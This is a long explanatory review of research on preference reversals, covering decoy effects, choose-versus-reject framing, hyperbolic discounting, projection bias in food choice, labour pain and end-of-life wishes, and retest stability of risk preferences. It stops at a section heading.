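Ignorance is a less convincing explanation for a reversal when one option is simply bigger. Hsee (1998) found that people shown 7 ounces of ice cream overflowing a small cup valued it more highly than other people valued 8 ounces in a cup too large for it. Similarly, people judged a dinner set of 24 intact pieces more favourably than others judged a set with the same 24, seven more intact pieces and a few broken ones. People who saw both options side by side favoured the larger amount.

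Vonasch, Hung and colleagues (2023) repeated these studies in *"Less Is Better" in Separate Evaluations Versus "More Is Better" in Joint Evaluations* and called the replication "mostly successful". A conference talk on the work, *Interpreting studies where the main finding replicates but not the control condition* (2025), gives the results for 403 participants as effect sizes, which express a difference in standard deviations. When people saw only one option, the preference for less appeared again in Hsee's first, second and fourth studies. The effect size rose from 0.70 in the original to 0.99 in the replication for the first study, but fell from 0.74 to 0.32 for the second and from 0.97 to 0.76 for the fourth.

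The more obvious result, that people prefer the larger amount when they see both options, held up less well. That preference fell from 0.92 to 0.33 in the second study and from 0.37 to 0.09 in the fourth. The new figures use a version of the measure based on differences within each person, so they are not strictly comparable with the old ones, but 0.09 is close to zero on either version.

Hsee's explanation depends on both results. If people undervalue 8 ounces only because they can't tell whether it is a lot, then putting 7 ounces beside it should correct the error. The talk concludes that the proposed mechanism may lack support. In *The adding-and-averaging effect in bundles of information*, Weaver and Garcia propose instead that people average the parts of a single bundle but add them up when they compare two. Broken plates lower the average quality of a dinner set without reducing the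 number of usable pieces. But this account also predicts that people comparing two sets will clearly favour the larger one, so the weak result in the control condition is a problem for it too.

### An option that nobody wants

Adding a third option can also change which of two options people choose. Suppose a diner is using a guide to choose between a five-star restaurant 25 minutes away and a four-star restaurant 15 minutes away. The guide then adds a one-star restaurant, also 15 minutes away. Hardly anyone will eat there, but it makes the four-star restaurant look good by comparison, because that one is just as close and much better. Researchers call the added option a decoy and the option it helps the target. If the diner ranks the first two restaurants by what they offer, the third should not affect the choice between them.

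Joel Huber and colleagues reported in 1982 that decoys can change which option people choose. Later researchers found decoy effects in diamond sales and used decoys to encourage people to have bowel-cancer screening. But in 2014 Yang and Lynn reported failures to replicate the effect, and other researchers debated the conditions under which it occurs.

Lee, Mazar and Morewedge (2026), in *Why Context Influences Preferences Elicited with Willingness to Pay Less Than Preferences ...*, suggest that the answer depends partly on how researchers ask. They had some people choose between the options and others state the most they would pay for each. The table gives the share of people who favoured the target, first without a decoy and then with one. In the first apartment experiment, people in the choice group rated how likely they were to choose each apartment.

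| What the options differed in | Favoured by choice | Favoured by stated price |
|---|---|---|
| Restaurants: stars and driving time | 33% → 63% | 2% → 6% |
| Apartments: size and walk to work | 52% → 73% | 81% → 77% |
| Restaurants again, with other values | 30% → 52% | 91% → 92% |
| Apartments: last renovation and commute | 19% → 43% | 44% → 39% |
| Apartments: distance to supermarket and commute | 49% → 65% | 48% → 57% |

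Every decoy changed people's choices, but in the first four rows none reliably changed the prices people stated. Lee and colleagues think a question about price makes people recall what similar things cost elsewhere, so the other options matter less. This works only if some feature of the options is correlated with market prices, as size is for apartments. Neither feature in the last row is a good guide to the rent, and in that row the decoy's effect on prices was not reliably different from its effect on choices.

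The restaurant results are weaker evidence than they seem. Only 2 per cent of people put a higher price on the target in one experiment and 91 per cent did in the other, so a decoy had little room to lower the first figure or raise the second. The renovated apartments are a better test because the figure there was 44 per cent, which could move substantially in either direction. In that experiment, the decoy raised the share of people who chose the target by 24 percentage points, while the share who put a higher price on it fell slightly.

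With gambles, asking for a price distorted people's answers. Here, prices are steadier than choices, but they are not necessarily a better guide to what people want. Without a decoy, a third of people chose the nearer restaurant, but only 2 per cent would pay more to eat there, probably because people know that five-star dinners cost more than four-star ones. Stated prices may change less when a decoy is added because they partly reflect what people think restaurants charge.

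### Whom to award the child, and whom to deny

In 1993 Eldar Shafir reported that a majority may pick the same option whether they are asked which one to choose or which one to reject. In his best-known problem, participants imagined serving on a jury deciding which of two divorced parents should have custody of an only child. Parent A was average in everything. Parent B had a very close relationship with the child and an above-average income, but also travelled a lot for work and had minor health problems. When asked who should have custody, 64 per cent said Parent B. When asked who should be denied it, 55 per cent said Parent B, although the figure should have been about 36 per cent if the wording made no difference.

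Shafir argued that people look for strengths when they choose and for weaknesses when they reject. Parent B has more of both, so people have more reasons both to choose B and to reject B.

Chandrashekar, Weber and colleagues (2021), in *Accentuation and compatibility*, gave all eight of Shafir's original problems to 1,026 people. Two problems, both about lotteries, gave the same result as in Shafir's study. Four showed no effect, including the custody problem, where the percentages awarding and denying custody to Parent B added up to 102. The remaining two showed the opposite effect. In one of these, about political candidates, the candidate with more strengths and weaknesses received 9 per cent of the votes for and 71 per cent of the votes against, a total of 80.

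In 1997 Douglas Wedell proposed an explanation that allows for both directions. He suggested that people feel a greater need to justify a choice than a rejection, so they give more weight to the differences between options when choosing. The percentages choosing and rejecting the mixed option should therefore add up to more than 100 if it is the more attractive option overall, and to less than 100 if it is the less attractive one. Chandrashekar and colleagues asked participants how good each option was, and their data supported Wedell, as do two experiments by Lee and colleagues. In one, about 89 per cent of people chose an attractive mixed lottery and 45 per cent rejected it, a total of 134. In the other, only 18 per cent chose a small cereal bar that was high in fat and sugar but low in salt, and 48 per cent rejected it, a total of 66.

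In *Choosing, rejecting, and closely replicating, 30 years later*, Shafir and Cheek (2024) replied that the custody problem had become outdated. In 2022 they asked people how good or bad each trait was in a parent. Average working hours and a reasonable rapport with the child, which people had seen as neutral in the original study, now seemed quite positive. Frequent work travel had seemed bad in the original study, was rated neutral in 2017, and was rated bad again in 2022, perhaps because the pandemic had made working from home normal. Shafir and Cheek then wrote two new pairs of parents whose traits matched the original pattern of good, bad and neutral. With the first pair, 71 per cent awarded custody to the mixed parent and 57 per cent denied it, a total of 128 per cent. With the second pair, the total was 119 per cent, the same as in 1993.

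Anyone could excuse a failed replication this way, but Shafir and Cheek's case is much stronger because they measured the change and registered their new studies in advance. Wedell's account alone also does not easily explain the first new version. Paying less attention to the differences between two parents could bring a 71 per cent majority down towards 50, but it should not turn the majority against the same parent.

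The lotteries are a rough check on the claim about outdated traits, since odds and sums of money go out of date more slowly than opinions about business travel. Two of Shafir's three lottery problems still produced the effect after nearly thirty years, as the claim would predict, but the third was one of the two problems that produced the opposite effect. Shafir and Cheek also picked their new traits to suit the theory. They found that a majority can both choose and reject the same option, but the results from Chandrashekar and colleagues show that this should not be expected from an arbitrary mixed option.

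### More survivors or less suffering

Suppose a hospital can fund one of two treatments for the same cancer. Under treatment A, 88 patients in 100 survive, but all of them have painful mouth sores during treatment. Under treatment B, 80 survive and nobody has sores. A researcher can ask a person which treatment is more ethical to fund in at least three ways. In choice, the person picks A or B. In rating, the person scores each treatment, for example from −4 for very unethical to +4 for very ethical. In matching, the researcher leaves out one of the numbers, and the person fills in a value that would make the two treatments equally good.

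Suppose the researcher leaves out the 88, and she writes that A would have to save 84 patients to be as good as B. She is then valuing avoiding the sores at four survivors in every hundred. A actually saves 88, so by her answer A is better than B. If she picks B when she has to choose, she is valuing avoiding the sores at more than eight survivors in every hundred. Her two answers conflict, even though neither is unreasonable on its own.

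Tversky, Sattath and Slovic documented reversals between choice and matching in 1988 and proposed the prominence hypothesis to explain them. It holds that the more important attribute counts for more when people choose than when they match. For example, a shopper asked what price difference would make two brands equally attractive may say $20, then buy the better brand even when it costs $30 more. She can choose by the attribute that matters most to her, but matching requires her to put a dollar value on the difference in quality.

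Lemli and Landy (2025), in *Preference reversals in ethicality judgments of medical treatments*, tested pairs like A and B in three studies with 500 people in total. Each pair set a higher survival rate against relief from a symptom such as chest pain, eczema or depression. In the first study, different people did each task. In the second, students did the matching task and either choice or rating, with about two weeks in between. The figures are the average share of pairs in which people favoured the treatment with more survivors:

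| | Matching | Choice | Rating |
|---|---|---|---|
| First study | 85% | 57% | 62% |
| Second study | 59% | 46% | 42% |

In the first study, most answers favoured survival in every task, though the size of the majority varied. In the second study, the preference reversed between tasks. Most answers favoured survival in matching, but only a minority did in the other two tasks, a change that evenly balanced errors would not normally produce. There was still a lot of error. Depending on the symptom, 24 to 33 per cent of answers reversed in the expected direction and 13 to 22 per cent in the opposite one.

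The third study used only ratings and varied whether people saw the treatments in pairs or one at a time. For the tendonitis pair, people who saw both treatments together rated the more effective one 6.9 on a nine-point scale and the gentler one 5.6. People who saw them one after another rated them 6.1 and 6.0. A survival rate, like the number of entries in Hsee's dictionaries, is easier to judge when people can compare it with another.

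The prominence hypothesis fits these results only if suffering is the prominent attribute, perhaps because it is vivid and needs no arithmetic. If survival is prominent, as many people would assume, then people should have favoured survival more when choosing than when matching, and they did the reverse. Lemli and Landy admit that it is unclear which attribute is prominent. They suggest that people use quick rules in choice and rating and make careful comparisons in matching. But their matching task always asked for a survival rate, which may itself have drawn attention to survival, much as naming a price draws attention to the prize in a gamble. Asking people to fill in an amount of suffering instead would help to separate these explanations.

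These effects may also be larger than a typical pair of treatments would produce, because Lemli and Landy used pretests to choose their materials. They looked for symptoms that made people favour the gentler treatment when they saw one treatment at a time, and for survival rates that made people favour the more effective treatment when they saw both.

Reversals are easier to predict when money is the other attribute. In *The prominence effect in health-care priority setting*, Persson, Erlandsson and colleagues (2022) studied 1,348 people, including members of the Swedish public and international experts on setting priorities in health care. Participants first matched treatments so that a lower health risk exactly made up for a higher cost, then chose between them. If they were indifferent, they should have chosen each treatment about half the time. Instead, the public chose the treatment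 with the lower health risk 92 per cent of the time, and the experts 84 per cent.

A critic can reply that people need some way to break a tie, and that choosing the option that is better for health contradicts nothing they said before. Lemli and Landy avoided this problem by using fixed pairs that people had not made equal. But even a tie-breaker matters if officials always apply the same one, because they will keep choosing the more expensive treatment and other patients will go without care as a result. Oregon met a related difficulty when it ranked 709 pairs of conditions and treatments by cost-effectiveness to decide what its Medicaid programme would cover. Baron and Ubel (2001) recall in *Revising a priority list based on cost-effectiveness* that the list failed at once, and they examine the prominence effect as one reason such rankings seem wrong to people.

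### Putting a number on a year of headaches

Health economists need a number for how bad an illness is so that they can compare treatments as different as a headache cure and a hip replacement. They often get it by asking people to make a trade, and *Using Surveys to Calculate Disability-Adjusted Life-Years* describes two of the usual methods.

In the standard gamble, a person chooses between living with an illness for certain and taking a gamble that brings either full health or death. The researcher varies the odds until she finds the two options equally good. If this happens when the chance of full health is 0.8, life with the illness has a value of 0.8, where full health is 1 and death is 0. In the time trade-off, she says how much of her life she would give up to be healthy. If seven healthy years are as good to her as ten years with frequent headaches, life with the headaches has a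 value of 7 ÷ 10, or 0.7. In a third method, willingness to pay, she states the most she would pay for a treatment.

People's answers to each trade depend on something besides the illness. A person who hates risk will demand a very good chance of full health before she gambles with her life, which makes the illness look milder than it is to her. Willingness to pay depends on what she can afford. The time trade-off relies on the assumption that people will give up the same share of a long life as of a short one. *The Impact of Underlying Conditions on Quality-of-Life Measurement Among Patients with Chronic Wounds* lists this assumption among the problems with the method.

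Suppose that one person gives headaches a value of 0.8 by the standard gamble and 0.7 by the time trade-off. A treatment that prevents ten years of headaches then adds the equivalent of two healthy years by the standard gamble and three by the time trade-off. If the treatment costs $12,000, each healthy year costs $6,000 by the first method and $4,000 by the second. A rival treatment that costs $5,000 per healthy year by either method would rank first under the standard gamble and second under the time trade-off. If a health service had money for only one of them, its choice would depend on which method it used.

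A gap between 0.8 and 0.7 is not a preference reversal if both methods still rank headaches ahead of back pain. *Trust me; I know what I am doing* (Neumann-Böhme, Lipman and colleagues, 2021) illustrates a true reversal with a patient who chooses surgery over physiotherapy but would pay more for physiotherapy. The paper cites five earlier studies that found reversals in health decisions, and a 2008 study by Attema and Brouwer that tested whether different versions of the time trade-off agree.

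In their own experiment, 248 students of medicine or economics recommended treatments for a terminally ill patient and investments for a client. In each case, one option offered a good chance of a moderate gain and the other a small chance of a large gain. Students chose between the two options and also valued each separately by stating how many years in perfect health, or how much money, would be just as good. Some valuations were answers to open questions. For others, students worked down a list of rising amounts and marked where they would switch from the risky option to the certain amount.

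Half of all the answers showed the familiar reversal, in which a student recommended the safer option but put a higher value on the riskier one. Only 7 of the 992 answers reversed the other way, so careless answering can't explain much of this. Reversals were somewhat more common for health than for money (54 per cent against 48). The lists lowered the rate from 58 per cent to 44, probably because a list turns a valuation back into a series of choices.

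Training had less effect. Economics students reversed less often about investments than about treatments. Medical students reversed slightly less often about treatments than about investments when they answered open questions, but more often when they used the lists. Overall, they reversed more often than the economics students. The evidence that training helps people in their own field fell just short of statistical significance. The students were giving hypothetical advice for a flat fee of €10, and none was yet a doctor. Still, a patient who relies on a doctor's recommendation has some reason to ask whether the doctor compared the treatments directly or judged each one separately.

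### The same wishes with different weights

In most of these experiments, people seem to want the same things throughout, but the task changes how much of one they would give up for another. The woman who matched treatment A with treatment B thought avoiding the sores was worth four survivors in one task and more than eight in the other, but both times she wanted patients to live and not to suffer. Hsee's students presumably liked dictionaries to be large and have clean covers, however many they saw. Telling them the range of distortion changed how much they would pay for better sound but not their wish for it.

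For this reason, surveys show more reliably which attributes matter to people than how much each one matters. If patients care about survival and pain whether they are choosing, rating or matching, a researcher can be fairly confident that they value both. The researcher needs a second method to check the rate at which patients would trade one for the other, and may find a range instead of a single rate.

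Shafir's parents are one exception. Over the decades, people changed their minds about whether some of the parents' traits were good, bad or neutral, which goes further than a change of weight. Erlandsson, Lindkvist and colleagues (2020), in *Moral preferences in helping dilemmas expressed by matching and forced choice*, found another exception within a single study. They asked people how many male patients a project would have to save to be as attractive as one that saved a given number of female patients. Between 88 and 95 per cent wrote the same number, which gives a patient's sex no weight. When the same people had to choose between the two projects, over 80 per cent helped the women. Perhaps they needed something to break the tie, or perhaps they had favoured women all along and didn't want to express that as a number. The matching task alone would have suggested that the patients' sex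 made no difference to them.

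## How hunger, pain, illness and delay change what people choose

Someone can answer the same question differently on two days because her body has changed or because the outcome is closer, and the two often happen together. Suppose a man plans on Monday to eat an apple on Friday afternoon, but on Friday he takes a chocolate bar. He may be hungrier than he was on Monday, which makes the chocolate worth more to him. Or he may be no hungrier, but give the pleasure of eating it extra weight because it is now seconds away instead of four days away. A bigger lunch should make him choose the apple again if he switched because of hunger. It won't help much if he switched because the chocolate was so close, but having to order his snack in advance will.

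### Why a near reward can overtake a larger one

Economists have traditionally assumed that people discount the future at a constant rate, so that each day of delay removes the same percentage of a reward's value. Under this assumption, the passing of time alone never reverses a choice. For example, a woman who discounts by 3 per cent a day might choose between £50 on one date and £100 twenty days later. On the day she could collect the £50, the £100 is worth about £54 to her (100 × 0.97²⁰), so she waits. A month earlier, both sums are worth less to her by the same proportion, so she still prefers the £100.

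Many psychologists prefer the hyperbolic formula, which James Mazur set out in 1987: V = A/(1 + kD). V is the present value of a reward, A its amount, D the delay, and k a number that is higher for more impatient people. Suppose k is 0.1 per day:

| Days until the £50 | Value of the £50 | Value of the £100 | She prefers |
|---|---|---|---|
| 30 | 50 ÷ 4 = £12.50 | 100 ÷ 6 = £16.67 | the £100 |
| 10 | 50 ÷ 2 = £25 | 100 ÷ 4 = £25 | neither |
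| 0 | 50 ÷ 1 = £50 | 100 ÷ 3 = £33.33 | the £50 |

She plans to wait for the £100 but then takes the £50, although her liking for money and her value of k haven't changed. A month ahead, the extra twenty-day wait for the £100 increases the number she divides by from 4 to 6, or by half. On the day the £50 is available, the same wait triples that number, from 1 to 3.

An apple and a chocolate bar both arrive at the same time, so it is less obvious how delay could reverse a choice between them. In *Predicting Hunger*, Read and van Leeuwen (1998) explain the reversal with a simpler rule: any benefit that is not immediate counts for half. Suppose a healthy snack brings 25 units of benefit when the person eats it and 200 later, while an unhealthy one brings 100 at each time. When she can eat straight away, she prefers the unhealthy snack, which is worth 100 + 50 = 150, to the healthy one, which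 is worth 25 + 100 = 125. When she chooses ahead, everything counts for half, so she prefers the healthy snack, which is now worth 112.5, to the unhealthy one, which is worth 100.

### Predicting a state from outside it

People often have to choose a meal, a holiday or a treatment in one state and experience it in another. Loewenstein, O'Donoghue and Rabin (2003), in *Projection Bias in Predicting Future Utility*, argue that people show projection bias, which means they foresee the direction in which their tastes will change but underestimate how far. After a huge dinner, for example, a person knows she will be hungrier in the morning but may still say she will skip breakfast.

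In the projection bias model, the predicted value of an option is (1 − α) times its value in the future state plus α times its value in the present one. An α of 0 means perfect prediction, and an α of 1 means the person expects no change. Suppose crisps are worth 10 to a woman when she is hungry and 4 when she is full, an apple is worth 6 either way, and her α is 0.4. She is hungry now and is choosing a snack to eat after tomorrow's lunch. She predicts that the crisps will be worth 0.6 × 4 + 0.4 × 10 = 6.4, so she picks them, but after lunch she would rather have the apple. Impatience does not explain the reversal, since both snacks are a day away when she chooses.

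Projection bias can also make people buy too many durable goods. A man whose enthusiasm for an exercise bike varies from day to day will overvalue it on a good day and undervalue it on a bad one. If he passes the shop every week and can't easily return the bike, one good day is enough to leave him with a bike he overvalued.

### Snacks chosen a week ahead

Read and van Leeuwen separated hunger from delay by offering free snacks to 200 people at their workplaces in Amsterdam, without telling them it was an experiment. People chose an apple, a banana, a chocolate bar, crisps or coated nuts for delivery in a week. Some chose just after lunch and others late in the afternoon, when most would be hungry, and delivery was set for one of the same two times of day. A week later the experimenters brought all the options and asked people to choose again. The figures for the delivery day are calculated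 from the rates at which people in each group changed their minds.

| When choosing ahead | When the snack came | Unhealthy snack, chosen ahead | Unhealthy snack, on the day |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hungry | Hungry | 78% | 92% |
| Full | Hungry | 56% | 88% |
| Hungry | Full | 42% | 82% |
| Full | Full | 26% | 70% |

When choosing in advance, people picked more unhealthy snacks for an afternoon when they expected to be hungry, which is a sensible forecast. But they also picked more if they were hungry while choosing, even when the snack would come straight after lunch (42 per cent against 26). If the first and last rows show what people want when their state stays the same, the full effect of hunger is 52 percentage points. People adjusted their choices by 36 points when they were hungry but expected to be full, and by 30 when they were full but expected to be hungry. These figures are shares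 of people, not values, so they give only a rough idea of α, but they suggest that people foresaw about 60 to 70 per cent of the change.

Delay had a separate effect. The people in the last row had just eaten lunch on both occasions, so they could predict their later appetite from their current one. Still, the share taking an unhealthy snack rose from 26 per cent on the first occasion to 70 per cent on the second. Read and van Leeuwen compare them to smokers who promise to quit after a last cigarette, even though they know how much they will want the next one. Decision noise cannot account for this, because it would produce about as many switches in each direction. Roughly 70 people switched from fruit to an unhealthy snack, and only 5 switched the other way. The weaker part of the study is its use of the time of day to measure hunger.

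### Groceries at the door

How soon the food will arrive should matter less for groceries than for a snack, because groceries last for days and a snack is eaten within minutes. Sadoff, Samek and Sprenger (2020), in *Dynamic Inconsistency in Food Choice*, tested this with 389 customers of two grocery shops in low-income parts of Chicago and Los Angeles. The customers signed up for free home deliveries and, a week before delivery, spent a fixed budget on foods from a list of 20. When the food arrived, the driver surprised them with extra items and let them make up to four exchanges. Every basket they could make at the door had also been available a week earlier.

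Forty-six per cent of customers exchanged at least one item. The revised baskets held less fruit and vegetables and more calories, mostly from fat. Some customers must have had ordinary reasons for an exchange, such as a neighbour's gift of bananas, but such reasons should not increase fat so consistently. Sadoff and colleagues also rejected noise as an explanation for the exchanges.

In later weeks, Sadoff and colleagues asked customers before each delivery whether they wanted to keep the option of making exchanges or commit to the basket they had ordered. Fifty-three per cent committed, but the share was higher among people who had made no exchanges (60 per cent) than among those who had (44 per cent). Offering the commitment had no detectable effect on what people ended up with. Sadoff and colleagues suspect that the people with the largest self-control problems are the least aware of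 them. Some people who turned down the commitment may also have known they would make exchanges at the door and been happy to do so.

### Buying food with less appetite

Researchers can directly alter an animal's bodily needs in the laboratory, and the nearest equivalent for people in everyday life may now be a prescription drug. GLP-1 receptor agonists, such as Ozempic and Wegovy, treat diabetes and obesity and reduce appetite. The economists Sylvia Hristakeva, Jura Liaukonyte and Leo Feler tracked the purchases of American households where someone started taking one. The study covered 2,602 such households and 2,602 similar ones without a user, according to CED Clinic's *The No-Hunger Games*. Households with a user cut their grocery spending by 5.3 per cent within six months, and their spending on savoury snacks by 10.1 per cent, according to the abstract in Human Progress' *GLP-1 Medication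 Adoption Is Changing Consumer Food Demand*. The researchers report in Produce Business' *No-Hunger Games* (2025) that these households also spent less on eating out.

A smaller appetite could reduce every purchase by the same proportion without changing how people rank foods. The larger fall in snacks suggests that their rankings changed too, though perhaps only slightly. In *Consumer Food Purchases After Glucagon-Like Peptide-1 Receptor Agonist Initiation*, Sørensen, Møller and colleagues (2026) compared the supermarket receipts of 293 Danes in the year before and the year after their first prescription. The average energy content of their purchases fell by 1 per cent, from 209.4 to 207.3 kilocalories per 100 grams. Sugar fell from 15.7 grams to 15.1, and the share of ultra-processed food also fell. On most measures, the purchases of 884 matched shoppers changed in the opposite direction.

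Receipts don't show why people's purchases changed, because someone who starts one of these drugs has often also decided to lose weight, as Sørensen and colleagues point out. That decision can change what people buy without changing what tastes good to them. In *Changes in Eating Behavior and Food Preferences After Semaglutide or Tirzepatide Initiation*, 38 adults reported weaker cravings for sweet and savoury foods after three months on the drugs. This suggests that appetite itself changed, but the study had no control group.

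### Before, during and after labour

Labour changes a woman's state within hours and then ends, so a researcher can ask about the same choice before, during and after it. The psychologist Jay Christensen-Szalanski did this with a small group of women in *Discount Functions and the Measurement of Patients' Values* (1984). About a month before the birth and in early labour, the women mostly preferred to avoid anaesthesia. Their preferences shifted sharply towards avoiding pain during active labour, and had shifted back a month after the birth.

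The women's return to their earlier preference after labour suggests that they had not simply learned the pain was worse than they had imagined, since that lesson would probably have kept them preferring anaesthesia. Christensen-Szalanski explained the pattern by discounting, since relief from pain counts for more when it is minutes away. But relief is also worth more when pain is severe, as it is during active labour. Unlike Read and van Leeuwen's study, this one cannot separate the two causes, because a woman in active labour cannot make a choice about immediate relief without also being in pain.

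Past experience may still affect what women prefer. In *Exploring Women's Preferences for Labor Epidural Analgesia*, pregnant women who had given birth more times were more in favor of an epidural, an injection near the spine that numbs the lower body. So were women with more education and income. The preferences women stated before the birth did not predict whether they had an epidural, though earlier research had found that they did. Kannan, Jamison and Datta note that many women who choose natural childbirth eventually ask for an epidural, and that being unprepared for this can leave them disappointed with the birth. They may feel this disappointment even if they are glad of the pain relief.

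### Wishes about life-sustaining treatment

People who write living wills assume they will still want the same treatment when they are dying. Two systematic reviews appear to disagree about how often people's wishes stay the same. *Stability of End-of-Life Preferences* (Auriemma, Nadiger and colleagues, 2014) found 24 studies with usable figures, and in 17 of them more than 70 per cent of preferences did not change. *Instability in End-of-Life Goals and Preferences of Patients Who Are Seriously Ill* (Murali, Poco and colleagues, 2025) reviewed 25 later studies covering 5,711 patients, and in 10 of them at least half of the patients changed their wishes.

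Much of the disagreement may come from how many times researchers asked. Murali and colleagues counted a patient as unstable if she changed her answer at least once, and researchers interviewed patients between two and seven times. Across the better studies, the share of unstable patients was about 7 percentage points higher for each additional interview. Murali and colleagues take this as a sign that wishes fluctuate and that occasional interviews miss it. But random errors in patients' answers would produce the same pattern. Suppose every patient has a settled wish but gives the opposite answer one time in ten. Then 18 per cent will seem to have changed their minds after two interviews, 41 per cent after five, and 52 per cent after seven.

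*The Stability of Treatment Preferences Among Patients With Advanced Cancer*, by Jabbarian, Maciejewski and colleagues (2019), followed 104 patients who preferred either life-prolonging care or comfort care. After a month, 81 per cent gave the same answer, but only 68 per cent gave the same answer throughout a follow-up of up to three months. The changes had no consistent direction, as one would expect if noise played a large part. *Change of Health and Change of Preferences on Life-Sustaining Treatment*, by Lou, Bern-Klug and Liu (2021), reports a lower rate of change. Over eight years, 700 of 5,646 older Americans, about 12 per cent, changed the wishes in their living wills. That figure may be too low, because people can change their minds without rewriting the document.

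Noise is unlikely to be the whole explanation. Older people tend to want less life-sustaining treatment shortly after a hospital stay than they did before it, and to return most of the way to their earlier wishes some months later. Murali and colleagues also found studies linking changed wishes to worse health, depression, hopelessness and a poor understanding of the prognosis. The last of these is a matter of belief, so a patient who asks for aggressive treatment because she thinks it could cure her may have the same values as one who knows it can't and declines it. Auriemma and colleagues found no consistent relation between changes in health and changes in wishes, so a doctor cannot assume that a patient who has got worse now wants something else.

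Broad aims might be steadier than wishes about particular treatments, such as a ventilator or a feeding tube, but the evidence is mixed. In *The stability of care preferences following acute illness*, frail older people rated six aims up to three times over 24 weeks. Only 61 per cent gave a stable rating to extending life, compared with at least 80 per cent for each of the other five, which included comfort and independence. But most participants rated those five as important from the start, which left less room for disagreement between interviews. Across their 25 studies, Murali and colleagues found that patients changed their overall goals about as often as their wishes for particular treatments.

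The evidence is also sparse in some areas. Robinson, Dewhurst and colleagues (2025) found in *Exploring older people's end-of-life care preferences over time* that just over half of the measurements in this field were about particular treatments, and that studies included few people over 80 or from ethnic minorities.

### How bad an illness looks from outside

Healthy people who write a living will have to imagine an illness they have never had. They generally expect it to be worse than patients say it is. Loewenstein and colleagues cite a 1978 study that used a scale from 0 (death) to 1 (full health), in which members of the public rated life on dialysis at 0.39 and dialysis patients rated it at 0.56.

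Health services have to decide whether to use the public's ratings of illness or the patients' own. By the public's rating, keeping a patient alive for ten years on dialysis is worth 3.9 healthy years, and a transplant that replaced those ten years with perfect health would add 6.1. By the patients' rating, the figures are 5.6 and 4.4. Using the patients' rating therefore gives more weight to keeping people alive as they are and less to curing them.

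Patients may rate their lives more highly because they have adapted. They find new routines and pleasures, and healthy people underestimate how much this will help. In a 2001 study, Jepson, Loewenstein and Ubel asked people waiting for a kidney transplant to predict their quality of life in a year's time, with and without a new kidney. Those who got a kidney had a lower quality of life than they had predicted, and those who did not had a higher one.

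But patients may also use the scale differently. Someone who spends three days a week among other dialysis patients might rate a life at 0.6 because it compares well with theirs, though she would have rated the same life at 0.4 before she fell ill. Her rating would have risen without any improvement in how she feels. Following the same people for a year doesn't rule this out, since they can change how they use the scale during that year.

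Loewenstein and colleagues give two reasons to think that adaptation matters more than differences in how people read the scale. If patients and the public were only reading the scale differently, defining its points more precisely should have narrowed the gap between their ratings, but the gap grew. And when researchers got healthy people to think about how they might adapt, their ratings moved closer to the patients'.

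A similar error occurs with coffee mugs, where it can be measured in dollars, so nobody has to interpret a scale. People who had been given a mug asked $6.37 for it on average, and people without one offered $1.85. Owners guessed that the others would pay $3.93 on average, and non-owners guessed that owners would ask $4.39. Each group predicted a little over half of the actual gap between the two prices, close to the share that Read and van Leeuwen's workers predicted for hunger. Loewenstein and colleagues mention noise as a possible exception. People seem to expect to get used to noisy surroundings, but they tend to find the noise more and more irritating.

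### Which choice should count

Ulysses had his sailors tie him to the mast because he knew he would want to steer towards the Sirens. Most people side with that earlier choice. From a distance, he could compare the song with the shipwreck without either being close enough to distort his judgment. In the snack example, the healthy snack brings a total benefit of 225 units and the unhealthy one 200, but only the person choosing in advance picks the healthy one. Many of the people concerned also support the earlier choice. Half of the grocery customers chose to bind themselves, and the women in Christensen-Szalanski's study returned to their original view once labour was over.

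The best argument for the later choice is that the person making it knows what the state is like. A healthy man who refuses dialysis in advance may be rating life on dialysis at 0.39 when he would come to rate it at 0.56. A woman who turns down an epidural a month before labour is predicting a pain she doesn't feel, and projection bias is a reason for her to distrust that prediction. The later self also has to live through the result. It seems harsh to hold a woman in severe pain to a plan she made when she was comfortable.

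These arguments apply to different causes of reversal. If the person's state has changed, and she will still be in it when the outcome arrives, she makes the later choice with a better idea of what the outcome will be like. If only the delay has changed, she has learned nothing about the outcome, and there is more reason to follow the earlier choice. Reversals during labour are hard to judge because both the woman's state and the delay have changed, and because the birth matters to her for years afterwards as well as during the pain. She is the best judge of the pain at the time, but not necessarily of how she will later feel about the birth.

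Sadoff and colleagues object that economists who treat long-run preferences as the true ones are following a tradition. They therefore tried a third standard, which favours neither the earlier nor the later choice. They estimated what each customer valued using only the foods she never exchanged. By this measure, half of the people who revised their baskets made themselves worse off. Forcing everyone to keep the first basket would harm about 15 per cent of customers if their advance choices reflect what they really value, and about 30 per cent if their choices at the door do. Binding only the customers who made themselves worse off by the third standard would harm between 0.2 and 7 per cent, but someone would have to estimate each customer's values and overrule her choice at the door.

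For dying patients, Murali and colleagues recommend less reliance on documents and more preparation for deciding at the time. That works for patients who can still decide, but many are unconscious or confused, which leaves the earlier document or a relative's judgement. Auriemma and colleagues found that wishes to refuse treatment were generally more stable than wishes to receive it, so a recorded refusal is safer to follow than a recorded request. But if doctors follow a refusal that the patient no longer holds, she dies, and they can't ask her a month later whether she has changed her mind, as Christensen-Szalanski did with the mothers.

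## How stable preferences are over years and through shocks

Researchers usually test whether preferences last by asking the same people the same question twice, months or years apart, and calculating the correlation between the two sets of answers. This retest correlation is 1 when the first answers predict the second perfectly, and 0 when they don't help predict them. Most of the research is about attitudes to risk.

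### What a retest correlation measures

A retest correlation can be low even if nobody has changed. Suppose a survey asks people to rate their willingness to take risks from 0 to 10, and their real willingness never changes. They still answer a little too high on some days and a little too low on others. If the real differences between people have a variance of 3 and these errors add 2, the answers have a variance of 5. The question's reliability, the share of that variance due to real differences, is 3 ÷ 5 = 0.6.

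If real differences between people account for 60% of the variance in their answers to a question, and random error accounts for the rest, the retest correlation will be 0.6 even when the trait is perfectly stable. This is because the real differences are the same at the second interview, but the errors are new. A researcher who knows the question's reliability can correct for this by dividing the observed correlation by the reliability. If the same question gave a correlation of 0.45 after ten years, the corrected figure would be 0.45 ÷ 0.6 = 0.75, which suggests some real change.

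The correlation also misses changes that everyone shares. Suppose three people rate themselves 2, 5 and 8. If they later answer 3, 6 and 9, the correlation is 1, although the average has risen. If they instead answer 8, 5 and 2, the average is unchanged, but the most cautious person and the boldest have swapped places. So a population's average can stay the same while individuals change, or shift while they keep their order.

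In real data, average preferences are often stable while individuals' preferences are not. In *On the Stability of Social Risk Preferences for Health and Wealth*, Attema, L'haridon and van de Kuilen (2026) repeated an earlier experiment in which members of a large Dutch panel made risky choices that affected the health or wealth of two strangers. The group behaved much as before. For example, most people disliked inequality, and people were less cautious about losses than about gains. But individuals' earlier and later answers were only modestly correlated.

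### Asking people about risk and watching them gamble

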